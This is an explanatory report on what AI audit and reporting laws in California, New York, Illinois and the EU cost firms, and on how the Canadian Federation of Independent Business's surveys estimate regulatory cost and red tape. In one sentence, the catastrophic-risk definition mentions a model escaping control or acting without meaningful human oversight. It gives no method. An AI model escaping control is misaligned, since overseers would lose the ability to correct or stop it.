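# Compliance Cost and Red Tape in AI Audit and Reporting Mandates: What Business Surveys Can Measure

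## AI audit and reporting laws, and the meaning of compliance cost and red tape

Compliance cost is everything a firm spends to meet a rule: staff time, fees, equipment, computing and delay. Red tape is the part of that cost that a government could remove without reducing the rule's benefit to the public. Business groups and governments have tried to measure both for decades, often by surveying firms. The Canadian Federation of Independent Business (CFIB), a small-business lobby group, has published survey-based estimates since 2005, and the European Investment Bank, the European Union's public lender, asks firms about regulation in its yearly investment survey. Artificial intelligence is a newer subject for these measurements. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require AI developers to assess their models, publish safety plans or report accidents, and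 Illinois will also require the largest developers to pay for an independent audit every year.

The Illinois audit requirement has drawn the sharpest complaints about cost. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, over the objections of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), submitted to a House committee that May, called the audit clause "an impossible compliance obligation". The clause requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but NetChoice said that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models (the most computing-intensive ones), that nobody certifies auditors for the work, and that the bill creates no process for producing either. It argued that developers would have to hire auditors who don't exist or risk a fine. It also said that audits would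 take money away from research and that investors would value Illinois companies less because of the unpredictable costs. NetChoice asked legislators to drop the audit, or at least to commission a study first of whether the auditors and standards could exist in time.

The testimony doesn't estimate what an audit would cost. The only dollar figure it gives is a $3 million fine, which the law allows only for repeat violations; the fine for a first violation is capped at $1 million. Some of its objections also don't apply to the law as passed. NetChoice criticized a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a provision on "child safety risk", but neither phrase appears in the operative sections of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) or in the matching sections of the version the state Senate passed earlier. NetChoice may have worked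 from a different draft. Its complaint that "meaningful human oversight" is vague does apply to the final text, but New York's law contains the same words, so the complaint is not specific to audits.

The point about missing standards still holds. California's legislators had faced the same problem a year earlier. State Assembly committee amendments to SB 53 would have required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final California law requires no audit, and the Illinois date is two years earlier than the one California considered. The Illinois statute requires an audit and "describes a profession that does not exist," according to the summary line of *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication for accountants.

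OpenAI endorsed SB 315, although it is one of the companies that will have to buy the audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI's statement calling the bill "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". Uniformity is a large part of the bill's appeal to OpenAI. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the company sees near-identical laws in three states as the basis for a national standard, an arrangement it calls "reverse federalism". Anthropic also supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported.

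When a firm that will pay for a mandate endorses it, that is some evidence that the firm expects the cost to be bearable, but poor evidence of the amount. A company with billions in revenue can absorb a cost that would hurt a smaller rival, and it might even gain from the rival's trouble. *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026) reports that critics of SB 315 made roughly this argument. They saw a law that leading AI companies wanted and that created new barriers for startups. One of them, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, told Reed that the audit was what set Illinois apart and that "everything else is defensible". The direct barrier to startups is lower than this suggests, because the audit duty begins only when a developer's revenue passes $500 million.

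Supporters have tended to describe these laws as light, referring to their design rather than their cost in dollars. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 called its approach "very light-touch" because the bill relied on transparency and covered only the most powerful and expensive models. Neither side of the Illinois debate presented a measured cost, and neither could have, because the first audits under the law are more than a year away.

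### Who must do what, and when

All three state laws apply to frontier developers, which are firms that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They put heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. The laws also address the same "catastrophic risk," defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* found the three states' definitions virtually identical.

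The EU's AI Act instead bases one set of duties on how a system is used, so software for screening job applicants counts as "high-risk" however little computing went into it. A separate set covers general-purpose models, such as those used in chatbots.

| Law | Who it binds | Main duties | Start date | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | January 1, 2026 | No |
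| New York RAISE Act | Same | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, registration | January 1, 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | All of the above, plus a yearly audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers of AI for uses such as hiring, credit, education and policing, or of AI inside regulated products | Risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, conformity assessment | December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems; August 2, 2028 for systems inside products | For some systems |
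| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers, with more duties where a model poses "systemic risk" | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for systemic risk also evaluations, incident reports and security | August 2, 2025 | No |

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin (2025) described the law as the first of its kind in the nation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) that December, she wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Amendments she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York and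 Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026), so California's is the only one of the three in force in early December 2026. New York has already opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Each state law centers on the frontier AI framework, a public document in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons,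 within 30 days. Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report by the time it is released. A model card or system card, the technical summary that developers already commonly publish with a model, satisfies this duty if it contains the required information.

Incident reports are due sooner. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. California ordinarily allows 15 days. Large developers must also send New York and Illinois a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. Both states require a disclosure statement that names the company's owners and contacts, and both charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. Illinois requires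 the statement to be renewed every year, while the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives a period of two years. Both states cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* and the Illinois Act.

The Illinois Act requires a developer to hire an outside party once a year to check the developer's compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor doesn't have to rerun the developer's tests or decide whether a model is safe, though checking that a firm followed its own framework will mean looking at what the firm tested and found. Press coverage has tended to describe the audit more broadly, as an inspection of the AI itself. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*,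 is typical.

Under the Act, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier-model safety, and gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The final report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the firm's internal controls in detail and carry the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. These requirements affect the price of an audit. For example, reading on site is slower than reading in the auditor's own office, and the rule against conflicts of interest shrinks an already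 small pool of auditors.

Europe has postponed its most expensive duties. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27 and moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reported. AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery has until August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The regulation also adds prohibited uses and widens the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year when the regulation came into force. Providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The AI Act presumes that a model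 trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

### What counts as a cost

In arguments like NetChoice's, "compliance burden" lumps together several kinds of cost. For a large frontier developer that releases a new model in 2028, the compliance cost under the Illinois Act is the total of the auditor's fee, the lawyers' hours, the engineers' time on risk assessments, the computing used for those assessments, and the revenue the firm loses if the release has to wait for the transparency report.

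Administrative cost is the part of compliance cost spent on producing and sending information, such as the hours a developer spends converting the risk summaries into the machine-readable format Illinois requires. Substantive cost is the part spent on changing what the firm does, such as adding security around a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run the model). An audit can cause both. The auditor's fee is administrative because it pays for a report. If the auditor finds that staff skipped a promised test and the firm then runs it, the cost of the test is substantive.

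The state laws let developers decide much of what compliance requires. A framework has to describe how the firm sets thresholds and protects its model weights, but the laws do not specify how many tests are enough or how strong the security must be. They do penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework. A firm can therefore comply cheaply by promising little. Each further commitment adds work and, in Illinois, gives the auditor more to check. For this reason alone, two developers could report very different compliance costs under the same law, and the higher figure might well belong to the more careful firm.

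Not all of this spending happens because of the law. The baseline is what the firm would have spent on the same work if the rule did not exist, and subtracting it from compliance cost gives the attributable cost:

attributable cost = compliance cost − baseline

New York's legislature nearly conceded that the baseline is large. In the findings that open the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily, as an industry best practice. They wanted a law because not all developers were disclosing consistent and sufficient information. For a developer that already published a framework and would have kept it up to date, routine updates are part of the baseline, while having a lawyer check the document against the ten required topics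 is an attributable cost.

Because the three laws overlap, the baseline also depends on which law's cost the analyst is estimating. By January 2028, when the Illinois framework duty begins, every large frontier developer will already need a very similar document for California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advised developers to start from the materials they had prepared for those two states. An analyst who counts only the costs that Illinois adds will find that the framework costs almost nothing and that most of the added cost comes from the audit. But if analysts in all three states do the same, each taking the other two laws as given, none of their estimates will include the shared cost, which developers will still pay.

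### Two definitions of red tape

None of these terms separates useful spending from waste. "Red tape" is meant to, but people use the phrase to mean different things.

CFIB's definition of red tape comes from Bomal and Cruz's *Canada's Red Tape Report*, which divides regulation into two categories. Justified regulation has social benefits that outweigh its costs. Red tape covers excessive rules (unfair, overly costly, poorly designed or contradictory ones), unnecessary delays and poor government customer service, and it yields "no clear benefit". To estimate the amount of red tape, CFIB asks business owners how far the regulatory burden could fall without sacrificing the public interest. On this basis, it labelled C$17.9 billion of a C$51.5 billion national total as red tape in 2024. A rule that has some benefit, but less than its cost, doesn't fit either definition exactly, though the phrase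 "overly costly" presumably makes it red tape.

Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public administration, defined red tape more narrowly in *A Theory of Government "Red Tape"* (1993), and refined the definition in later work. He used the term for rules and procedures that remain in force and impose a compliance burden without advancing their purpose. Some never work, perhaps because their drafters misunderstood the problem, while others stop working when circumstances change. Under this definition, a burdensome rule that achieves its purpose is not red tape, even if firms resent it. Bozeman also proposed a second definition, under which a rule is red tape for a particular group if it serves nothing that the group values. The same form can therefore be red tape for the company that fills it in but not for the official who reads it.

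The two definitions can classify the Illinois audit differently. Suppose that audits catch developers who have departed from their frameworks, but cost far more than the catches are worth. The audit would then be red tape by CFIB's test but not by Bozeman's. If instead no auditing standards emerge and the auditors sign whatever the developers hand them, the audit is red tape under both definitions, even if it is inexpensive. NetChoice's main argument is of this second kind. When it warned that the audit requirement "becomes theater", it was predicting that the rule would fail at its purpose, and a low price would not answer that objection. Its remarks about investors and research budgets concern cost, so their force depends heavily on the audit's price.

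CFIB's and Bozeman's definitions also differ on delay. If an Illinois official took months to answer a developer's question about its disclosure statement, CFIB would count the wait as red tape. Bozeman's definition covers rules and procedures, so it would exclude a delay caused by an understaffed office.

Both definitions classify whole rules as good or bad, but a worthwhile rule can still contain waste. Treating red tape as removable cost allows for this. The disclosure statements may contain such waste. Illinois and New York both require a new statement whenever the reported information materially changes. Illinois also requires a yearly renewal, which may add very little to the information the state already has if nothing has changed. In addition, Illinois requires a privately held developer to list everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of the company in the past five years, whereas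 a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50 percent or more. An official might have a good reason for wanting the longer list, in which case the cost of compiling it is not red tape.

Every version includes that "if". CFIB cannot call a rule overly costly without some idea of its benefits, and Bozeman cannot call one ineffective without knowing what would happen in its absence. The judgement is sometimes easy. If two states ask for the same facts about the same incident, a reader can compare the forms and see whether the second adds any information, without first deciding what incident reporting as a whole is worth. No such comparison is available for the audit. Its benefit, if it has one, is a lower chance of an event that kills dozens of people or destroys a billion dollars' worth of property, and most years would pass without such an event even if nobody audited. A developer can count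 the hours its staff spend with the auditor, but it has no record of any accidents the audit prevented, and most of the people those accidents would have hurt are outside the company.

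## How the Canadian survey turns owners' answers into a national cost

CFIB estimates that regulation cost Canadian businesses C$51.5 billion in 2024, based on a survey of its own members. The survey ran from July 4 to September 8 of that year and received 2,891 responses. Bomal and Cruz kept 2,230 after filtering the responses and removing outliers. They don't say how many of the other 661 were incomplete and how many were outliers, but the loss is normal for this survey. Wong (2018), in *The Cost of Government Regulation on Canadian Businesses*, set aside about a quarter of the responses to the 2017 round.

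The questions cover federal, provincial and municipal rules together, including taxes. The 2020 questionnaire, which CFIB printed in the report's 2021 edition, asked how many hours a week the owner and staff spent on government forms. It asked separately about hours spent on other compliance work, such as reading rules, training, and meeting accountants and lawyers. Owners then estimated their yearly spending on accounting software and professional fees, and their spending over three years on equipment and renovations "solely to comply with regulations". They also said whether regulatory delays had cost them nothing, up to 5 percent of weekly sales, or 6 percent or more. The 2024 survey collected the same items but shortened the three-year period to two years.

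Few small businesses keep timesheets for compliance work, so the answers are mostly guesses. The word "solely" also appears only in the question about equipment. An accountant who prepares a tax return usually produces accounts that the owner would want anyway, and CFIB's calculation doesn't subtract that baseline part of the fee.

### One firm's answers

For each firm, CFIB calculates:

annual cost = (weekly hours × hourly wage × 52) + fees and required spending + lost sales

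(The printed equation has "weekly wages", but the list of symbols defines the wage as hourly, which is the only reading that works.)

Take an invented landscaping company that consists of an owner and one employee. They spend four hours a week on compliance and leave the rest to an accountant and a lawyer, who charge C$14,000 a year. Over two years they also spent C$6,000 on safety equipment that the rules required. Their payroll is C$120,000. The calculation runs as follows:

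- Time: 4 hours × C$34 × 52 weeks = C$7,072
- Fees: C$14,000
- Equipment: C$6,000 ÷ 2 = C$3,000
- Lost sales: 2% × C$120,000 × 0.5 = C$1,200
- Total: C$25,272, or C$12,636 per person

CFIB takes the hourly wage from Statistics Canada's average earnings for businesses of the same size and province, not from the owner. The C$34 in the example is close to the rate implied by CFIB's results for the smallest firms. An owner who could have billed customers C$90 for that hour gives up more than C$34. The loss may be smaller for an owner who fills in forms on a quiet evening.

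In 2024, 39 percent of respondents reported a minor loss of sales from delays and 17.5 percent a major one, and CFIB converted these answers into an average loss of 2.0 percent. Bomal and Cruz don't show the conversion, but counting a minor loss as 2.5 percent (the middle of its range) and a major loss as 6 percent (the bottom of its range) gives the same result. These two values also reproduce the 1.9 percent that Wong reported for 2017. To calculate the lost-sales line, CFIB multiplies the 2.0 percent by payroll and by the national ratio of business net income to labour costs, for which the example uses an invented value of 0.5. Payroll times that ratio is a rough estimate of profit, so the formula in effect counts 2 percent of each firm's estimated profit as a cost. As Bomal and Cruz describe the method, it assigns this cost to the landscapers whether or not they reported any delays.

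This component is probably too low for firms that do lose sales, because their rent and salaries stay the same and profit falls by more than 2 percent. It could be too high for the country as a whole, since a customer who gives up on one contractor may hire another.

CFIB also assumes that every business spends at least one hour a week on compliance, which at C$34 an hour comes to C$1,768 a year. This minimum raises the average, whether CFIB changes lower answers to one hour or drops them. The amount is trivial for a firm of 15 people, but for someone who works alone it is about a sixth of the average cost per employee among the smallest firms. CFIB accepts only answers below 30 hours a week per employee. That limit is very high, since a sole owner could report spending almost four-fifths of a full-time job on compliance, whereas the average in the smallest firms is just under four hours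 a week per person.

### From 2,230 firms to the whole country

CFIB sorts the firms into five size classes and counts the owner as an employee. Within each class it adds up all the costs and divides by all the employees. The results for 2024 were:

| Employees | Hours per employee | Wage cost per employee | Fees, equipment and lost sales per employee | Total cost per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
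| Fewer than 5 | 198 | C$6,698 | C$3,510 | C$10,208 |
| 5–19 | 79 | C$2,440 | C$2,468 | C$4,908 |
| 20–49 | 39 | C$1,286 | C$2,080 | C$3,366 |
| 50–99 | 29 | C$1,003 | C$1,862 | C$2,865 |
| 100 or more | 8 | C$281 | C$1,093 | C$1,374 |

CFIB then multiplies each total by the number of people in Canada who work for businesses of that size, and adds the five products to get C$51.5 billion. A million people in the smallest firms add C$10.2 billion, compared with C$1.4 billion for a million people in the largest, so any error in the top row of the table has a large effect on the national figure. Bomal and Cruz also put all unincorporated self-employed people in that row, reasoning that most of their businesses are sole proprietorships or partnerships.

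The bottom row, for businesses with 100 or more employees, has a different weakness. Bomal and Cruz note that the results for this group, which would include any frontier developer, rest on fewer than 40 responses. Yearly hours per employee in the group fell from 17 in 2020 to 8 in 2024. It is more likely that a different few dozen firms answered than that Canada's larger employers halved their compliance time in four years.

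The figure of 735 hours that "the average business" spent on regulation in 2024 comes directly from the sample, without the adjustment for size. According to CFIB's guide to its research methods (2025), 38.5 percent of respondents to its other surveys that year had fewer than five employees. The share among all private businesses in Canada was 76.1 percent. At the averages in the table, a firm of three people spends about 590 hours a year and a firm of ten about 790, so a sample with the national mix of sizes would probably give a figure below 735.

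### The rise since 2020

Bomal and Cruz report that the cost of regulation rose by 13.5 percent after inflation between 2020 and 2024, from C$45.4 billion to C$51.5 billion. They twice call this a $5 billion increase, but the difference is C$6.1 billion. The percentage is correct.

A change of method accounts for some of the increase. CFIB limits how much a firm's professional fees and equipment can add to the estimate. In 2020 the cap on each was C$5,000 per employee per year. For 2024 CFIB raised it to C$10,000 for professional fees and C$6,000 for equipment, to adjust for inflation and higher median costs. By CFIB's conversion, C$5,000 in 2020 was worth about C$5,850 in 2024, so the equipment cap roughly kept pace with prices, but the cap on fees rose by about 70 percent in real terms.

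The landscaping company shows what this can do. Its fees come to C$7,000 per person, which is under the new cap, so all C$14,000 counts. Under the old cap, adjusted for inflation, only C$11,700 would have counted, and the firm's total would have been C$11,486 per person instead of C$12,636. The measured cost goes up by 10 percent although the firm spends exactly the same. (This assumes that CFIB cuts high answers down to the cap. If it discards them instead, the old method would have left the firm out altogether.)

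CFIB had a reason to change the cap, since a fixed cap would hide a real rise in fees. But it could also have applied the old caps to the 2024 answers and published both totals. Because it didn't, nobody outside CFIB can say how much of the C$6.1 billion is real. Cruz, Gormanns and colleagues (2015) were more open about this problem in an earlier edition, *Canada's Red Tape Report 2015*. They told readers that raising the caps from C$4,000 to C$5,000 had affected the cost per employee, especially in the smallest firms. Bomal and Cruz list the new caps in their appendix, but they attribute the 24 percent rise in professional fees per employee to higher labour costs and greater use of accountants and software.

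The caps don't apply to time, so they can't explain the whole increase in cost per employee. In the smallest firms, hours per employee rose from 165 to 198. At C$34 an hour, the extra time is worth about C$1,120, more than half of the real increase in those firms' cost per employee.

Over a longer period, though, compliance hours have fallen while the cost has risen. Cruz and colleagues estimated that businesses spent 818 million hours on compliance in 2014, and the 2024 figure is 768 million. Over the same decade, the cost in constant dollars rose from C$47.5 billion to C$51.5 billion, although it dropped to C$44.5 billion in 2017 and had barely recovered by 2020. CFIB's *2026 Red Tape Report Card* (2026) nevertheless describes steady growth over the past decade, and its chart shows the cost climbing from C$36.0 billion in 2017 to C$38.8 billion in 2020 and C$51.5 billion in 2024. The chart's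 figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the increase since 2020 looks like 33 percent instead of 13.5.

### Who answers, and what the margin of error covers

Bomal and Cruz give their survey a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. This is the standard figure for a yes-or-no question put to a random sample of 2,891 people (0.98 divided by the square root of 2,891). It measures how far a result might be wrong because chance picked an unusual set of respondents. This margin doesn't apply to the C$51.5 billion total, whose uncertainty depends on how widely the dollar answers vary within each class, and Bomal and Cruz publish no range for it.

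The larger problem is that the respondents selected themselves. They are business owners who chose to join a group that campaigns against red tape and then chose to fill in a survey about it. The 2024 respondents amounted to less than 3 percent of the membership. The 2020 questionnaire opened by asking for members' views to "show governments that reducing red tape is important". Owners who spend a lot of time on paperwork have more reason to reply than those who hardly notice it, and respondents who hope to influence governments have little reason to give low estimates.

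A bigger sample wouldn't correct the estimate if the owners who answer spend more on compliance than other owners with firms of the same size. If they spent a hypothetical 30 percent more, ten times as many responses would shrink the margin of error to 0.6 points, but the estimate would still be about 30 percent too high.

CFIB acknowledges in its guide that most of its surveys use opt-in samples, and that extending the results beyond its members requires some assumptions. It defends the practice by saying that its respondents resemble Canadian business fairly well by region and industry, and that reweighting usually changes national results by only about two percentage points. It also cites a 2003 OECD handbook, which found that surveys of business associations' members can be reliable on output. These are reasonable points about many of CFIB's surveys. But weights for size, sector and province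 can't correct for differences between respondents and other owners in how burdened or annoyed they are. The OECD finding concerns output, which has much less to do with an owner's decision to join a lobby group than experience of regulation does. The match by industry is also loose, since retailers made up 24 percent of CFIB's respondents in 2024 but only 10 percent of private businesses.

None of this shows that the bias is large. A direct test would require asking members and non-members with firms of the same size the same questions, and CFIB's reports contain no such comparison. The closest is a survey of 1,535 American businesses that CFIB commissioned from the polling company Ipsos Reid in 2012. Cruz and colleagues used it to show that regulation costs less in the United States, at $4,240 per employee in the smallest firms against $6,683 in Canada. But the American respondents came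 from a pollster's sample and the Canadian ones from a lobby group's membership, which may explain some of the gap.

CFIB defends its total as a conservative, "rock-bottom" estimate. It leaves out lost innovation and productivity, the stress on owners, and the additional rules for publicly traded companies, which CFIB doesn't survey. The caps also remove some very high answers that may be accurate. So the figure may well be lower than the full economic cost of regulation. But the costs it does include could still be too high. For example, if owners overstate their weekly hours by 50%, the wage component is 50% too high.

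Politicians have used the number without such qualifications. In a House of Commons speech on openparliament.ca, a member of Parliament cited the total of 768 million hours and listed "waiting on approvals" among the tasks that took up that time. The survey's questions about hours don't mention waiting, which CFIB covers separately under lost sales.

### Statistics Canada's estimates

Statistics Canada's Survey of Regulatory Compliance Costs found that small and medium-sized firms spent C$4.76 billion on compliance in 2011, according to the *Evaluation of the Paperwork Burden Reduction Initiative* (2013) by ISED, the federal industry department. CFIB's estimate for 2012 was more than six times as high, at C$31.7 billion in 2014 dollars.

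Scope explains much of the difference. The official survey covered the cost of completing required forms at firms with fewer than 500 employees and less than C$50 million in revenue, according to *The impact of regulatory compliance costs on business performance*, a later federal study that used the data. The survey excluded lost sales as too difficult to measure accurately. CFIB includes lost sales, training and renovations, and covers businesses of every size.

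Statistics Canada also asks different questions. It asks separately about 11 kinds of requirement, such as payroll remittances and sales tax, including how many submissions the firm made, how long staff spent on them and what those staff earn. An owner can look up the number of payroll remittances, but not the weekly hours spent on "regulation". For the 2011 survey, the agency selected about 30,000 firms itself, so firms didn't have to belong to a lobby group to be included. The 35 percent that responded may differ from those that didn't, so this sample could be biased too.

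The two surveys agree on some important points. In the official results, compliance cost C$1,029 per employee in firms with one to four employees and C$149 in firms with 100 to 499. That ratio of about seven to one is close to the ratio between CFIB's smallest and largest classes in 2024. Both series also declined slightly between 2005 and 2011 or 2012. The official figures give some support to CFIB's treatment of the self-employed, because a business with no employees spent C$1,034, almost the same as the cost per employee in the next class up. CFIB's finding that small firms bear a higher cost per employee therefore has good independent support, but its national total does not.

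Statistics Canada has also published research that counts rules instead of estimating their cost. *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025) uses a software tally of every requirement in federal regulations, which rose by 37 percent between 2006 and 2021, from about 234,000 to 321,000. The study links this increase to slower GDP growth but doesn't assess the rules' benefits. A count gives a one-line form the same weight as an expensive safety standard. A rising count also doesn't necessarily mean that businesses report spending more time on regulation. Over roughly the same years, the time spent by CFIB's average respondent fell from 910 hours in 2005 to 677 in 2020. The two trends could both be accurate, because CFIB's figure includes provincial and municipal rules and its sample changed from round to round.

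## How the survey decides what share of the cost is red tape

CFIB calculates the C$17.9 billion of red tape by multiplying the C$51.5 billion total by the average percentage that owners say governments could cut, which was about 35 percent in 2024. Bomal and Cruz applied the same percentage to time, so 268 million of the 768 million hours that businesses spent on compliance also count as red tape. The division between red tape and necessary regulation therefore depends entirely on one survey question.

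CFIB printed the question in the 2021 edition of *Canada's Red Tape Report*. The question asked owners "roughly what percentage of your business's regulatory burden could governments reduce", provided the cuts came "without sacrificing the public interest (i.e. health and safety, environmental objectives)". Owners had to ignore COVID-19 rules and write an approximate percentage in an empty box. Bomal and Cruz describe the 2024 answers in the same terms.

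Read literally, the words in brackets limit the public interest to health, safety and the environment. But the federal rules that owners most often called burdensome in 2024 were income taxes (62 percent), payroll taxes (59 percent) and sales tax (58 percent). Tax paperwork exists to raise revenue, so an owner who read the question this way could have counted all of it as removable. Most owners probably didn't read it that closely, but the question included no guidance on rules that prevent fraud or fund public services.

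The question is also about the share of the burden that is red tape, not the share of the rules. An owner who answers 35 percent may think that about a third of the rules are useless, or that every rule is necessary but the forms are about a third too long. Bomal and Cruz obscure this difference when they write in their highlights that red tape accounted for "35% of business regulations".

Owners may not be thinking of money when they estimate a burden. Vergeer (2017), a doctoral thesis on regulatory burden in the Netherlands, found that entrepreneurs judge it by cost, feasibility and perceived benefit. Suppose that two forms take ten hours each, but an owner sees no point in one of them and resents it twice as much. That form accounts for half of the cost but two thirds of the felt burden. If the owner answers "two thirds", CFIB will multiply the total dollar cost by two thirds and overstate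 the waste.

### The average and the differences by firm size

The 2024 average is based on 1,622 answers. CFIB used 2,230 responses for its cost estimate, and about 2,550 owners answered the survey's questions about stress and productivity, so the average leaves out several hundred owners who took part. Bomal and Cruz don't say whether these owners left the box empty or CFIB removed their answers. The 2020 questionnaire had no "don't know" option for this question, although the next one did. Owners with no idea had to guess or skip it, and if many skipped it, the average overrepresents owners with firmer opinions.

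The average also gives every owner's answer the same weight, however much the firm spends. Suppose one firm spends C$100,000 a year on compliance and its owner says 10 percent could go, while another spends C$10,000 and its owner says 60 percent. Their average answer is 35 percent, which comes to C$38,500 of their combined C$110,000, but the owners called only C$16,000 removable (C$10,000 and C$6,000). The method could instead understate the removable cost if the owners with the highest costs also gave the highest percentages. CFIB could correct this without new data by multiplying each firm's percentage by that firm's own cost before adding up the results.

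CFIB has put the same question to American owners. CFIB's *Regulatory Costs in Canada and the United States* covers 1,765 businesses that it surveyed in 2021 with the Small Business Roundtable, an American coalition. The averages by firm size were:

| Employees | Canada, 2020 | United States, 2021 | Canada, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 28% | 33% | 38% |
| 5–19 | 28% | 39% | 34% |
| 20–49 | 28% | 41% | 33% |
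| 50–99 | 29% | 41% | 33% |
| 100 or more | 32% | 42% | 28% |
| All firms | 28% | 36% | 35% |

One of Bomal and Cruz's main findings is that red tape's share of the cost falls as firms get larger. That was true in 2024, but in 2020 the largest Canadian firms gave the highest figure, and in the United States the share rose with every step up in firm size except one. Any explanation of why small firms have a higher share would have to account for the opposite result in the other two surveys.

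The 28 percent for the largest Canadian firms is weak evidence because fewer than 40 of them answered. CFIB doesn't publish how widely the answers vary. If they typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points, which is a guess, 40 answers would give a margin of error of about eight points, and the gap between 28 and 33 percent could easily be due to chance.

### The increase since 2020

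In 2024 dollars, CFIB's estimate of red tape rose about 41 percent, from C$12.7 billion in 2020 to C$17.9 billion, while the total cost of regulation rose 13.5 percent. The rest of the increase came from owners attributing a larger share of that cost to red tape.

If the average answer had stayed at 28 percent, red tape in 2024 would have been:

0.28 × C$51.5 billion = C$14.4 billion

Higher costs explain C$1.7 billion of the C$5.2 billion increase, and some of that reflects the higher caps on fees and equipment that CFIB introduced in 2024. The other C$3.5 billion, about two thirds, arises because owners attributed a higher percentage of their costs to red tape than in 2020. The split depends on which change the analyst applies first. Raising the percentage while holding costs at their 2020 level adds C$3.1 billion, about 60 percent of the increase.

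Taken at face value, the new percentages imply that almost all of the regulatory cost Canada added in those four years was red tape. The cost of necessary regulation rose only from C$32.7 billion to C$33.5 billion. The results for time are stranger, because they imply that the average firm spent nine fewer hours a year on necessary rules than in 2020. Its total hours on regulation rose by 58, while its hours of red tape rose by 67.

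A change of seven points is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if half of the 1,622 owners had written 0 and the other half 100, the widest possible disagreement, the margin of error would be about 2.4 points. The Canadian average had also been steady before the change. It was 29 percent in CFIB's 2013 comparison with the United States, and a CFIB witness told a parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that owners thought roughly 30 percent of the burden could be removed.

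Regulation may really have become more wasteful after 2020, and some of the survey's results support this. The share of owners who found the language of government forms, documents and websites clear fell from 33 to 22 percent, and the share who wanted faster decisions from regulators rose from 50 to 58 percent. But the share who said they sometimes received conflicting information from government was almost the same in 2020 (75 percent) and 2024 (74 percent).

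Owners had also become more pessimistic about government. The share who were confident that the federal government was committed to reducing red tape fell from 15 percent in 2020 to 6 percent in 2024. Support for cutting the total number of regulations rose by eight points, which Bomal and Cruz attribute to growing frustration with the complexity, scope and volume of the rules. Frustration might raise an owner's estimate of the red tape share even if the rules stayed the same. The 2020 question also left out COVID-19 rules, which were probably among the most irritating that year. Different owners answered in each round, so part of the change could come from who replied. CFIB's data can't separate these explanations, and the meaning of the C$3.5 billion depends heavily on which of them apply.

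### What owners can't observe

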